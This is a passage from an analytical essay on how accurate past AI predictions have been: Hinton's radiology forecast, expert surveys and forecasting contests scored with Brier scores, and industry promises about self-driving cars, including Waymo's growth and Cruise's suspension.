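The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three quarters of all the medical AI devices it has cleared, so none of this was for lack of software. Estimates of how much radiologists use these models vary widely. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying it reported a high degree of success. Dans writes that nearly all now use it daily. Adoption may have grown quickly, but "using AI" can also mean different things. In CNN's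 *This job has become the ultimate case study*, radiologists describe using it to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and summarise reports. A radiologist who uses AI only for these tasks still makes every diagnosis.

### Why accurate programs did not replace radiologists

Most cleared programs answer a single question, such as whether a chest CT shows a nodule in the lung. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Running many narrow programs side by side doesn't produce a general reader, because their false alarms add up. Suppose a hospital runs 20 programs on a healthy patient's scan, and each correctly gives the all-clear 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is

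1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, complains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection programs can slow down radiologists, who have to check which detections are real. A single model such as RADAR could reduce the problem, but RADAR covers only one region of the body and one kind of scan.

Programs also lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital, by as much as 20 percentage points. This is another case of distribution shift, since hospitals use different scanners and keep records differently. Developers rarely test for it thoroughly. Of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses, which radiologists can't avoid. One radiologist told Mousa about a program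 that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

Keeping a doctor in charge doesn't fully solve these problems, because the program affects the doctor's judgement. In a 2004 study, specialists reading mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the tumour, which suggests the doctors were reassured by the absence of a prompt.

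Removing the doctor raises legal and financial obstacles. The FDA requires the maker of an assistive tool to show only that it performs as well as tools already on sale. A program that works without a doctor has to meet a much higher standard and must reject images it can't handle. Mousa gives IDx-DR as an example of one that succeeded. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and only in adults not already diagnosed with it. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, since one software fault could harm thousands of patients. IDx-DR's maker had to offer clinics its own compensation for errors. With most other programs, a hospital that let the software sign reports would take on the risk itself.

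Reading images is also only part of the job. In a 2012 study, staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar tasks. If software took over all the reading and everything else stayed the same, each scan would take 64% as much of a radiologist's time. The number of scans would have to grow by 1/0.64 − 1, or about 56%, to keep every radiologist busy. The share of time spent reading may be higher today, since many radiologists now work remotely and do little else. Automation is a much greater threat to them.

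Growth of 56% is plausible. In the early 2000s American hospitals replaced film with digital images, and the average wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. At one Vancouver hospital the change nearly doubled radiologists' productivity on CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Mousa attributes much of this to doctors ordering scans they would once have done without, because results come back sooner. But scanners also improved over those years, which made new uses possible, so the 60% can't all be a response to faster reading. The rules on approval and liability probably better explain why radiologists have kept their jobs so far, because they prevent hospitals from trying the cheaper alternative.

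### Was Hinton early, or wrong?

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to do most image interpretation together. According to The Decoder, he said AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

The prediction about accuracy can fairly be called early. When the five-year deadline passed in 2021, machines were better than radiologists only on narrow tasks. If "completely obvious" meant a 95% chance that machines would be better at reading scans in general by then, the forecast's Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. By the ten-year deadline, a single model had outperformed most of the radiologists it was compared with on abdominal CT, and general models were nearly as accurate as radiologists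 on a set of hard cases. A forecast in 2016 of ten to fifteen years would look well informed today.

The same defence doesn't work for jobs, because Hinton expected demand for radiologists to fall and it rose. Predicting that radiologists and AI will work together is also different from the prediction that made training new radiologists seem pointless. Demand could still fall, since some hospital executives want AI to read the easiest scans. David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network in New York State, says AI is right 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan. *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post by Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, quotes this figure. The figure alone is weak evidence of safety, because a program that called every scan negative would be right about all the negative ones. A hospital would need to know how often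 the AI clears a patient who is ill.

If the United States had followed Hinton's advice and closed its radiology training programmes from 2016 to 2025, it would have had about 10,000 fewer radiologists and trainees. That estimate assumes 1,000 training places a year, fewer than were on offer in 2025. Continuing to train radiologists, if Hinton had been right, would have left some doctors needing to retrain.

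## How accurate were expert surveys and forecasting contests?

In May and June 2016, researchers at Oxford, Yale and AI Impacts asked hundreds of specialists the same kind of question that Karpathy, Marcus and Hinton addressed individually. They used definitions and probabilities so that others could check the answers later. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). They left the topic out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views.

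The questions covered 32 specific tasks, four occupations and the point at which machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, even if the laboratory chose not to. Each person was asked about only four randomly chosen tasks, so between 24 and 52 people answered for each task.

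### How the wording changed the answers

Half the respondents gave the number of years until each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions measure the same beliefs, so the answers should agree.

Experts often gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for dates or probabilities. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer from people asked for dates was a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within 40 years, while the median from people asked for probabilities was 30%. The gap was much larger for one of the vision tasks, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects. People asked for dates gave it a 90% chance within six and a half years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within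 ten.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The combined answers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 45 years, but every job within 122 years. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the second date should not be later. Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. The two groups' forecasts for truck driving were less than half a year apart, possibly because the question was narrower and concerned a technology already being tested.

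### Scoring the 32 tasks in 2023

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the 32 tasks in February 2023. A task counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could do it within a year. He therefore reasoned that anything publicly achieved by February 2023 had been feasible by February 2022, about five and a half years after the survey. Using only the answers given as dates, he estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then. He judged that ten were, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

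To score the forecasts, he needed a probability for each task at five and a half years, but respondents had given only three points. He rounded down to the nearest of these, so if the median respondent gave a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, he entered 10%. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. This put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one, winning the World Series of Poker, at 90%. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.21.

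Six of the tasks Levermore had rounded to 10% had been achieved. Each added (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the experts' penalty, and together they account for 71% of it. Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to the experts, but interpolating linearly between the three points to estimate the value at five and a half years gives almost the same score. The rounding matters more for his next step, in which he asked how the experts would have done if they had expected every task to be achieved earlier, or every task later.

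| Experts' dates | Score with rounding | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.23 |

(Levermore's post gives 0.26 in its summary and 0.27 in its main text.) The experts seem to have picked almost exactly the right pace with rounding, but dates a fifth earlier or later would have done just as well with straight lines. The result is still evidence that researchers in 2016 weren't wildly too hopeful or too cautious about the next few years, but it doesn't support a more precise conclusion.

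The experts also showed little skill in picking which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random and got a score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would move fastest. But that shuffle scored worse than average, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each a 28% chance, would have set a tougher benchmark of 0.22. Levermore judged that the experts underestimated progress in text and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics.

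### Verdicts that could go either way

His verdicts were partly a matter of judgement, and he notes in the version that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that he changed two after readers challenged them. He had counted the strategy game *StarCraft* as solved, then reversed that verdict because DeepMind's program had beaten most professionals but not clearly the very best. He also decided that AI could explain its moves in computer games after all. These changes moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

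The whole change came from the second verdict, on explaining moves. The forecast for *StarCraft* was 50%, which adds 0.25 to the total whether the answer is yes or no. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so the new verdict added 0.8. The evidence for it was thin. ChatGPT had explained its own moves in a game of Scrabble and had given a clear account of made-up play by another program.

Judging whether a task was "feasible" raised a different problem. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best players at *Angry Birds* within six years, and Levermore marked this as not met because nobody had done it. But leading laboratories may have thought the game wasn't worth a year's work, in which case the forecast was right despite his verdict. The score is the same either way, because his rounding assigned this task a 50% probability. He guessed there was a 40 to 50% chance that laboratories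 would have managed two out of four such neglected tasks if they had tried a year earlier.

### Three vision tasks, judged again in 2026

Three of the 32 tasks concerned vision. The table gives the median answers to both versions of the question.

| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within ten years | Levermore, 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 50% | Met | Met |
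| Recognise an object after one labelled example | 4.5, 8, 20 | 25% | Not met | Probably met |
| Film a scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 50% | Met | Met |

For the first question, a system had to train on labelled pictures of some kinds of object and then sort pictures of entirely different kinds into the right groups. Networks such as DINO do this well by turning each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar objects. The question set no accuracy target, so it is easy to count as met.

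Levermore labels the third task "Generate video from a photograph", but the respondents answered a question about a system that starts from a short video, builds a three-dimensional model of the scene, and produces a realistic video from a substantially different angle. The example was a walk through a house along a new route. In 2020 researchers at Berkeley and Google introduced neural radiance fields, small networks trained on many pictures of one place to predict the colour and density at every point in it. A program can use these predictions to draw the view from places the camera never stood. The early models did badly on surfaces the camera had not filmed, and a new route through a house exposes many of those, so the verdict of "Met" in early 2023 was generous. Later methods made it practical to model whole houses, and generative video models can now fill the gaps with plausible surfaces.

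Recognising an object from one example is harder to judge. The survey's example was seeing one picture of a platypus and then recognising platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person would. Any current model would pass, but it has already been trained on thousands of platypuses. A fair test needs objects that appear nowhere on the web, perhaps invented ones, each photographed once and then half hidden in cluttered rooms. Current systems can compare a reference photograph with a new scene, so a well-funded laboratory could very likely build a system that passed within a year, which is all the definition requires. But "as well as a typical human" is a demanding standard when the best models still miscount objects that people count easily.

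The ten-year probabilities fell due in mid-2026, and the verdict on that one task largely decides how they score. If all three tasks are met, the average is

((0.5 − 1)² + (0.25 − 1)² + (0.5 − 1)²) / 3 ≈ 0.35

If the one-example task is not met, the score is 0.19. The half of the sample that answered with dates did better if the task is met. Their answers imply probabilities of about 90%, 57% and 50% at ten years, which score 0.15 if the task is met and 0.19 if it is not. The sample was split at random, so the difference is hard to explain except by the wording of the question.

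### The other ten-year forecasts

The ten-year probabilities for the 32 tasks add up to about 13, which is the number of tasks they imply would be feasible by mid-2026. At least 14 probably are: the ten that Levermore counted as feasible in 2023 and four others, which are translating as well as an untrained bilingual, writing a good school history essay, matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, and proving theorems good enough for top journals.

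Most of the other 18 are hard to decide from public evidence. But even if every one of them turned out the way respondents thought likelier, the score would be about 0.22, not much better than saying 50% to everything. The two mathematical tasks explain a quarter of that. The median respondent gave each of them a 5% chance within ten years, and 5% on something that happens scores 0.90. (Strictly, the theorem task also required the system to come up with the theorems itself. Moving it to the undecided group lowers the best possible score to 0.19.)

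The number of milestones that experts expected AI to reach was close to the actual number after six years, and close or a little low after ten. At both points, however, they had misjudged which milestones AI would reach. In 2016, for example, they thought AI was almost certain to master *Angry Birds* but had almost no chance of succeeding in the Putnam competition.

### Truck drivers

The survey's most relevant forecast for self-driving was about when machines could do a truck driver's job. The two halves of the sample, which usually disagreed, gave matching answers. The people who gave dates put a 50% chance ten years away, and those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 50%. Grace and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which produced the 2027 date in their abstract.

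The standard was high, since an occupation counted as automatable only when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, though nobody had to have adopted them. Driverless trucks do exist. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody driving. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though the software kept driving. By that autumn its trucks had covered about 100,000 miles without a driver, roughly what one long-haul trucker covers in a year. Another company, Kodiak, has supplied driverless trucks that carry sand on private roads in the oilfields of west Texas.

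These are Level 4 services, which need no human driver within set limits, but much of a trucker's job falls outside those limits. Truckers also drive in snow and through city streets, back into cramped loading docks and check that the load is secure. No company has shown a machine that does all of this better and more cheaply than people, so the job was not automatable when the ten years ended in 2026, and changing that during 2027 would take a great deal of progress. This was not a bad failure for the forecast, because the respondents had given automation by 2026 only an even chance. The year 2036 will be a better test of their judgement, because one half of the sample gave a 75% chance of automation by then and the other half gave 90%.

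Truck driving is still a useful comparison with tasks done on a computer. The median respondent expected an even chance of automated truck driving within ten years and of publishable mathematics within 50, but the mathematics came first.

### How later surveys moved the dates

Later surveys repeated some of the same questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a survey from late 2019, in which several near-term dates had moved earlier. AI Impacts ran two later rounds, in 2022 and 2023, which show how much opinion can change in about a year. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers that autumn, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

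| Even chance that machines can do | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which machines were expected to be able to do every task moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in a single year. Expected dates for the 32 original tasks moved 1.0 years earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, though 11 of them moved later. Since a year had also passed, the average expected wait shrank by two years.

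Question wording affected answers as strongly as it had in earlier surveys. In 2023, people who answered with dates gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years, while those who answered with probabilities said 34 years. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which received most of the attention. Both figures were shorter than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37 years, so the shift was real.

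Revised dates are useful only if respondents know what AI can already do, and there is reason to doubt that they do. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post found that respondents in 2022 had placed several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT could do within months, including at least one that AI had clearly achieved before the survey went out. The commenter suspected that the 2016 respondents had done well only by luck. Levermore had looked at the newer data only briefly, but he agreed that many tasks he considered finished still had a median date in the future. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to produce publishable theorems, about half the 43 years in the combined 2016 forecast but still far too long.

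### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasting contests reward accuracy, unlike surveys, which ask busy people for a quick opinion and pay the same whatever they answer. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, gave full probability distributions.

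Two of the four benchmarks tested vision. In Something Something v2, the system watches short clips of people handling objects and has to name the action, such as putting one thing behind another. The objects vary, so recognising them helps little unless the system also follows the movement. In the other, the system has to classify tiny pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten categories after an attacker has altered the pixels to mislead it. The remaining two were MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

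| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |

Both vision results fell inside the forecasters' 90% intervals, and both of the others fell outside. If the intervals had been sound and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been

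1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5%

The benchmarks were not independent, since MATH and MMLU both measured language models, and one unexpectedly strong year for those models would make both forecasts too low. The miss on MATH was also partly due to chance. Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50%, and it was announced on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

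Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. The prize for each benchmark was about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. But other forecasts without these limitations also underestimated progress. He had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026 with no limit on the distribution. The actual score in 2022 already matched the group's 75th percentile forecast for 2026.

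The forecast for June 2025 was 52% on MATH. This surprised Steinhardt at first because it seemed too optimistic, but systems almost reached that score three years early. The record was 69.6% in June 2023, and by 2025 leading models scored about 97% on a 500-problem subset.

If anything about the vision results was surprising, it was how slowly scores rose. The record for altered CIFAR-10 pictures did not pass 70.4%, the figure forecast for June 2022, until February 2023. On Something Something v2, Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% in June 2025, only two points above the record from three years earlier. Steinhardt found the lag on altered pictures worrying because that test measures how well a system withstands attack, while the other three measure ability. A forecaster who expected all areas of AI to speed up at the same time would have done badly, at least in this contest.

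### Did experts or professional forecasters do better?

Steinhardt suspected in 2022 that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. His own expectations for the MATH benchmark had been more cautious than theirs, and he thought he was more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

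Steinhardt changed his mind a year later in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), which compares several sets of forecasts made in 2022. His own forecasts did well. The MATH result for June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters predicted. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing models should already give about 74%.

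The comparison also included a tournament on long-term risks, whose participants were both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. In their first predictions for MATH in 2024, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%, apparently because many had not heard of Minerva. The experts had heard of it and did better. Steinhardt concluded that his low opinion of experts had come from hallway conversations, and that they do well when they have to write down numbers. These rankings rest on two benchmarks, though, and he judged the tournament's 2024 forecasts against Metaculus forecasts because the results weren't in yet.

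The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the same tournament's 169 participants on a broader set of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but these questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. On AI benchmarks, knowing the latest research may help more than general forecasting skill.

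### Predictions without probabilities

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review published by Air Street Press, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the next edition. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 31 of the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024 as fully right, or 53%. Of the ten made in 2025, two were right, five partly right and three wrong, which brings the total to 33 of 69, or 48%. Counting each partly right prediction as half raises the total to 57%.

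A hit rate like this is weak evidence of skill, because the authors choose what to predict and grade the results themselves. Whether getting half right is poor or excellent depends on how likely the predicted events were. The authors argue, with some justification, that most of their predictions are of unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. Readers could check this claim with a Brier score if each prediction had come with a probability. The breakdown by subject is more useful. Up to the 2024 edition, with half credit for partial successes, the authors scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics.

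The 2020 State of AI Report predicted that attention-based networks would "move from NLP to computer vision" and achieve the best results there. The report has since marked this prediction as right because vision transformers topped ImageNet soon afterwards. The prediction got the direction right while convolutional networks still dominated. But it was published in October, the same month Dosovitskiy and colleagues released their vision transformer, so it came only weeks before the main evidence for it.

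## What was promised for self-driving cars, and what had arrived by the promised dates?

From 2012 onwards, executives of companies developing self-driving cars made many public promises, most of them with deadlines between 2017 and 2021. Unlike the researchers who were asked about driverless trucks in the 2016 survey, these companies gained from giving early dates, because they were raising money, recruiting engineers and lobbying for new laws.

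Some promised a working system that members of the public could try. Others promised a self-driving car in mass production or on sale. The boldest promised that self-driving cars would take over a large share of journeys.

### Twelve promises and their due dates

*Dude, where's my self-driving car?* (Hawkins, 2024) collects many of the best-known promises, as Gizmodo did in 2021. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, made his promise in September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, spoke about his son in a TED talk in March 2015. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, published his forecast on Medium in September 2016. Elon Musk made the 2019 promise at an event for Tesla's investors. RethinkX is a think tank that forecasts how technologies spread.

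| Kind | Who and when | Promise | Due | What existed then | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working system | Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | "Ordinary people" can ride in self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Trial rides near Phoenix with staff at the wheel | Yes, from 2020 |
| Working system | Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive | Partly |
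| Production | Wang Jing, Baidu, 2015 | Self-driving cars on sale in China | 2020 | Trial robotaxis with staff at the wheel | No |
| Production | Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals, for ride-hailing | 2021 | Trial rides in Miami with staff at the wheel | No |
| Production | Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | Approved, not yet available | Yes, March 2021 |
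| Production | General Motors, 2018 | Mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2019 | Test cars with ordinary controls | No |
| Wide use | Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His 11-year-old son will never need a driving licence | About 2020 | Driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area | Not for most people |
| Wide use | Business Insider, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Test fleets, and many cars with driver assistance | Depends on the definition |
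| Wide use | John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | 2021 | Trial rides with staff at the wheel | No |
| Wide use | RethinkX, 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles in shared self-driving electric cars | 2030 | Not yet due | About 0.01% of miles so far |
| Wide use | Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | Several hundred cars | No |
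| Wide use | Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million Teslas whose drivers could go to sleep | Mid-2020 | Driver assistance that needed constant supervision | No |

Only Brin's and Honda's promises had clearly come true by late 2026. Honda's was by far the least ambitious. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when alerted. Honda's Level 3 car could drive itself only in slow motorway traffic in Japan, and the company leased just 100 of them. In 2021, Gizmodo congratulated Honda on being only three months late.

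Brin's forecast came true on time if riding with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who can take over, counts as "experiencing" a self-driving car. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began offering such rides to volunteers around Phoenix in April 2017, within his five years. Cars with no driver that anyone could order did not arrive until October 2020.

Business Insider's forecast of 10 million cars is even harder to judge because, as Gizmodo points out, the site did not expect all of them to be fully autonomous. By 2020 carmakers were selling millions of cars a year that could steer, accelerate and brake while the driver watched the road. The forecast can be considered correct if those cars count as self-driving, but it was wrong by a factor of thousands if only cars without a driver count.

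In 2019 Musk promised "over a million Tesla cars on the road with full self-driving hardware" by the middle of 2020. That sounds like a statement about the equipment in the cars, but he also claimed that a driver could go to sleep, which made it a forecast about self-driving. In 2024 Hawkins was still warning Tesla drivers not to sleep at the wheel.

Musk had given earlier dates. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy" in about two years, and in October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself across America by the end of 2017. The 2019 promise was for a little over a year ahead, so in more than three years the predicted wait had shrunk by only about a year. Having missed two deadlines, though, Musk had good reason to allow more time for the third. The nearest thing to the promised drive came at the end of 2025, eight years late, when a Tesla owner reported crossing from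 Los Angeles to South Carolina without touching the controls. The owner was supervising, so the trip wasn't driverless.

Urmson was describing a goal for the team rather than making a forecast, and he was talking only about his son. Hawkins, writing in 2024 when the son was 20, reads the remark as implying that self-driving cars would be everywhere by the time he turned 16. Since July 2025 Waymo has let 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix ride alone, so a few American teenagers can now do without a licence for many of their journeys.

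### How far off was wide use?

Zimmer's forecast was far too high, and it still would be with a deadline five years later. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Waymo now provides somewhat more than half a million a week across the United States, mostly through its own app. Even if all of those were Lyft rides, self-driving cars would provide only about 3% of Lyft's rides, and Zimmer had promised more than half.

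RethinkX's forecast of a 95% share is for 2030. In November 2026 Waymo's cars were covering 6 million driverless miles a week, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. That is about 310 million miles a year, or roughly 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion Americans drive. Reaching 95% would take about 13 doublings in four years, or one every three to four months. Waymo's rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling every six or seven months, and growth has slowed since.

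RethinkX also described its date as within ten years of regulatory approval. American states make their own rules for driverless cars and have approved them at different times, so the ten years have no single starting date. A defender of the forecast could argue for 2033, ten years after California allowed paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Even with the extra three years, meeting the forecast would require a doubling about every six months until 2033.

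### Brooks's list of industry predictions

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a longer list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars by major executives, which the roboticist first compiled in the late 2010s. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018. By Brooks's reading, none of the 18 has come true, even late.

If the executives had been giving median forecasts, each with an even chance of success, and the outcomes had been independent, all 18 would fail about once in 260,000 tries. Even if each promise had only a 15% chance, the probability that all would fail is

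0.85¹⁸ ≈ 5%

The outcomes were not independent, because every company faced much the same technical problem and one shared mistake about its difficulty could make them all miss their dates. The list therefore counts as far fewer than 18 separate pieces of evidence. It is still strong evidence that executives either gave dates they did not believe they had an even chance of meeting, or badly misjudged the problem.

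Brooks also applies a strict standard. He holds that in 2017 "self-driving" meant a car that needed no human input after being given a destination. He doesn't accept that Waymo's cars meet this standard, because they can get help from remote staff. A more lenient judge might count a prediction as correct if it said only that some city would have driverless taxis by a certain year.

Some forecasts of the time did much better than those on the list. In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years. It expected companies to restrict them to particular uses and places, and warned that proving them reliable might take years. Waymo opened such a service to the public in 2020, and Gizmodo called the forecast "remarkably prescient". McKinsey's forecast was easier to get right because any of several companies could fulfil it, whereas an executive's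 promise could fail if one company ran into trouble.

By the end of 2019 many people had become pessimistic about self-driving cars. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, had admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Bryan Salesky, who ran Argo AI, the company developing Ford's software, said that the 2021 car would work only in a particular part of a city, at a limited speed, and would not be for sale. Ford had originally announced a Level 4 car for ride-hailing fleets, so this was less of a retreat than it seemed. Ford and its partner Volkswagen shut Argo down in 2022.

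Autocar suggested that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone who didn't live in Phoenix. Less than five years later, anyone in San Francisco could order one. Autocar is a British magazine, and its estimate may turn out to be more accurate for Britain. Readers who had dismissed the whole industry because of its broken promises would also have been surprised.

### Were the promises meant as forecasts?

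Hawkins thinks the companies set such early dates to attract money. He cites an estimate that more than $160 billion went into the industry over about 12 years, and says that annual funding peaked at $12.5 billion in 2021. These figures must count different things, because $160 billion over 12 years averages about $13 billion a year, which is more than the peak. But both are large, and funding fell after the promised dates had passed.

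Car executives may also have promised dates for self-driving cars because they feared looking outdated if they didn't. Max Warburton, an analyst quoted by Autocar, said that people had told them "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs about to be disrupted.

Executives with either motive could still have believed their own dates. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its self-driving company, Cruise, and Ford invested $1 billion in Argo, which would be hard to explain if the promises were only for show. It's difficult to tell salesmanship from honest error without internal forecasts to compare with the public ones. Either way, a date from a company that needs investors deserves less weight as evidence.

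### Phoenix and San Francisco

Waymo tested cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in late 2017 and began charging for rides a year later, but with safety drivers on board. In late 2019, Autocar reports, it wrote to customers in its Phoenix trial that cars would soon arrive without safety drivers. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to anyone in about 50 square miles of suburbs, where the roads are wide and it seldom rains. It did not open a service to everyone in a dense city until nearly four years later.

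For a time Cruise seemed to be ahead. General Motors bought the company in 2016 and told investors in 2021 that it could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In June 2022 Cruise won permission to charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco at night. Brooks describes it as the first company with a regular service in the downtown of a major city. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco, day and night.

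On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and braked, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay still after certain kinds of crash. General Motors halted the service across the country, then gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

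Whether a promise seems to have been kept can therefore depend on when one checks. A forecast of competing driverless taxi services in San Francisco would have looked correct in September 2023, when two companies were running them there, but wrong by the end of October.

Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco in June 2024. By August it was gradually starting service in Los Angeles, where more than 150,000 people were waiting for access, according to Fortune (2024). It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as promised. It promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026, and had opened all five by the end of February.

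### From 50,000 rides a week to half a million

The table shows the number of paid rides per week that Waymo has reported. The figures come from Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Claims Journal (2026) and Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

| Date | Paid rides a week |
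|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "more than half a million" |

Weekly rides grew fivefold in the first 11 months, an increase of 200,000, and doubled in the next 11, an increase of 250,000. As with ImageNet scores, whether progress was slowing depends on whether one measures absolute or proportional change.

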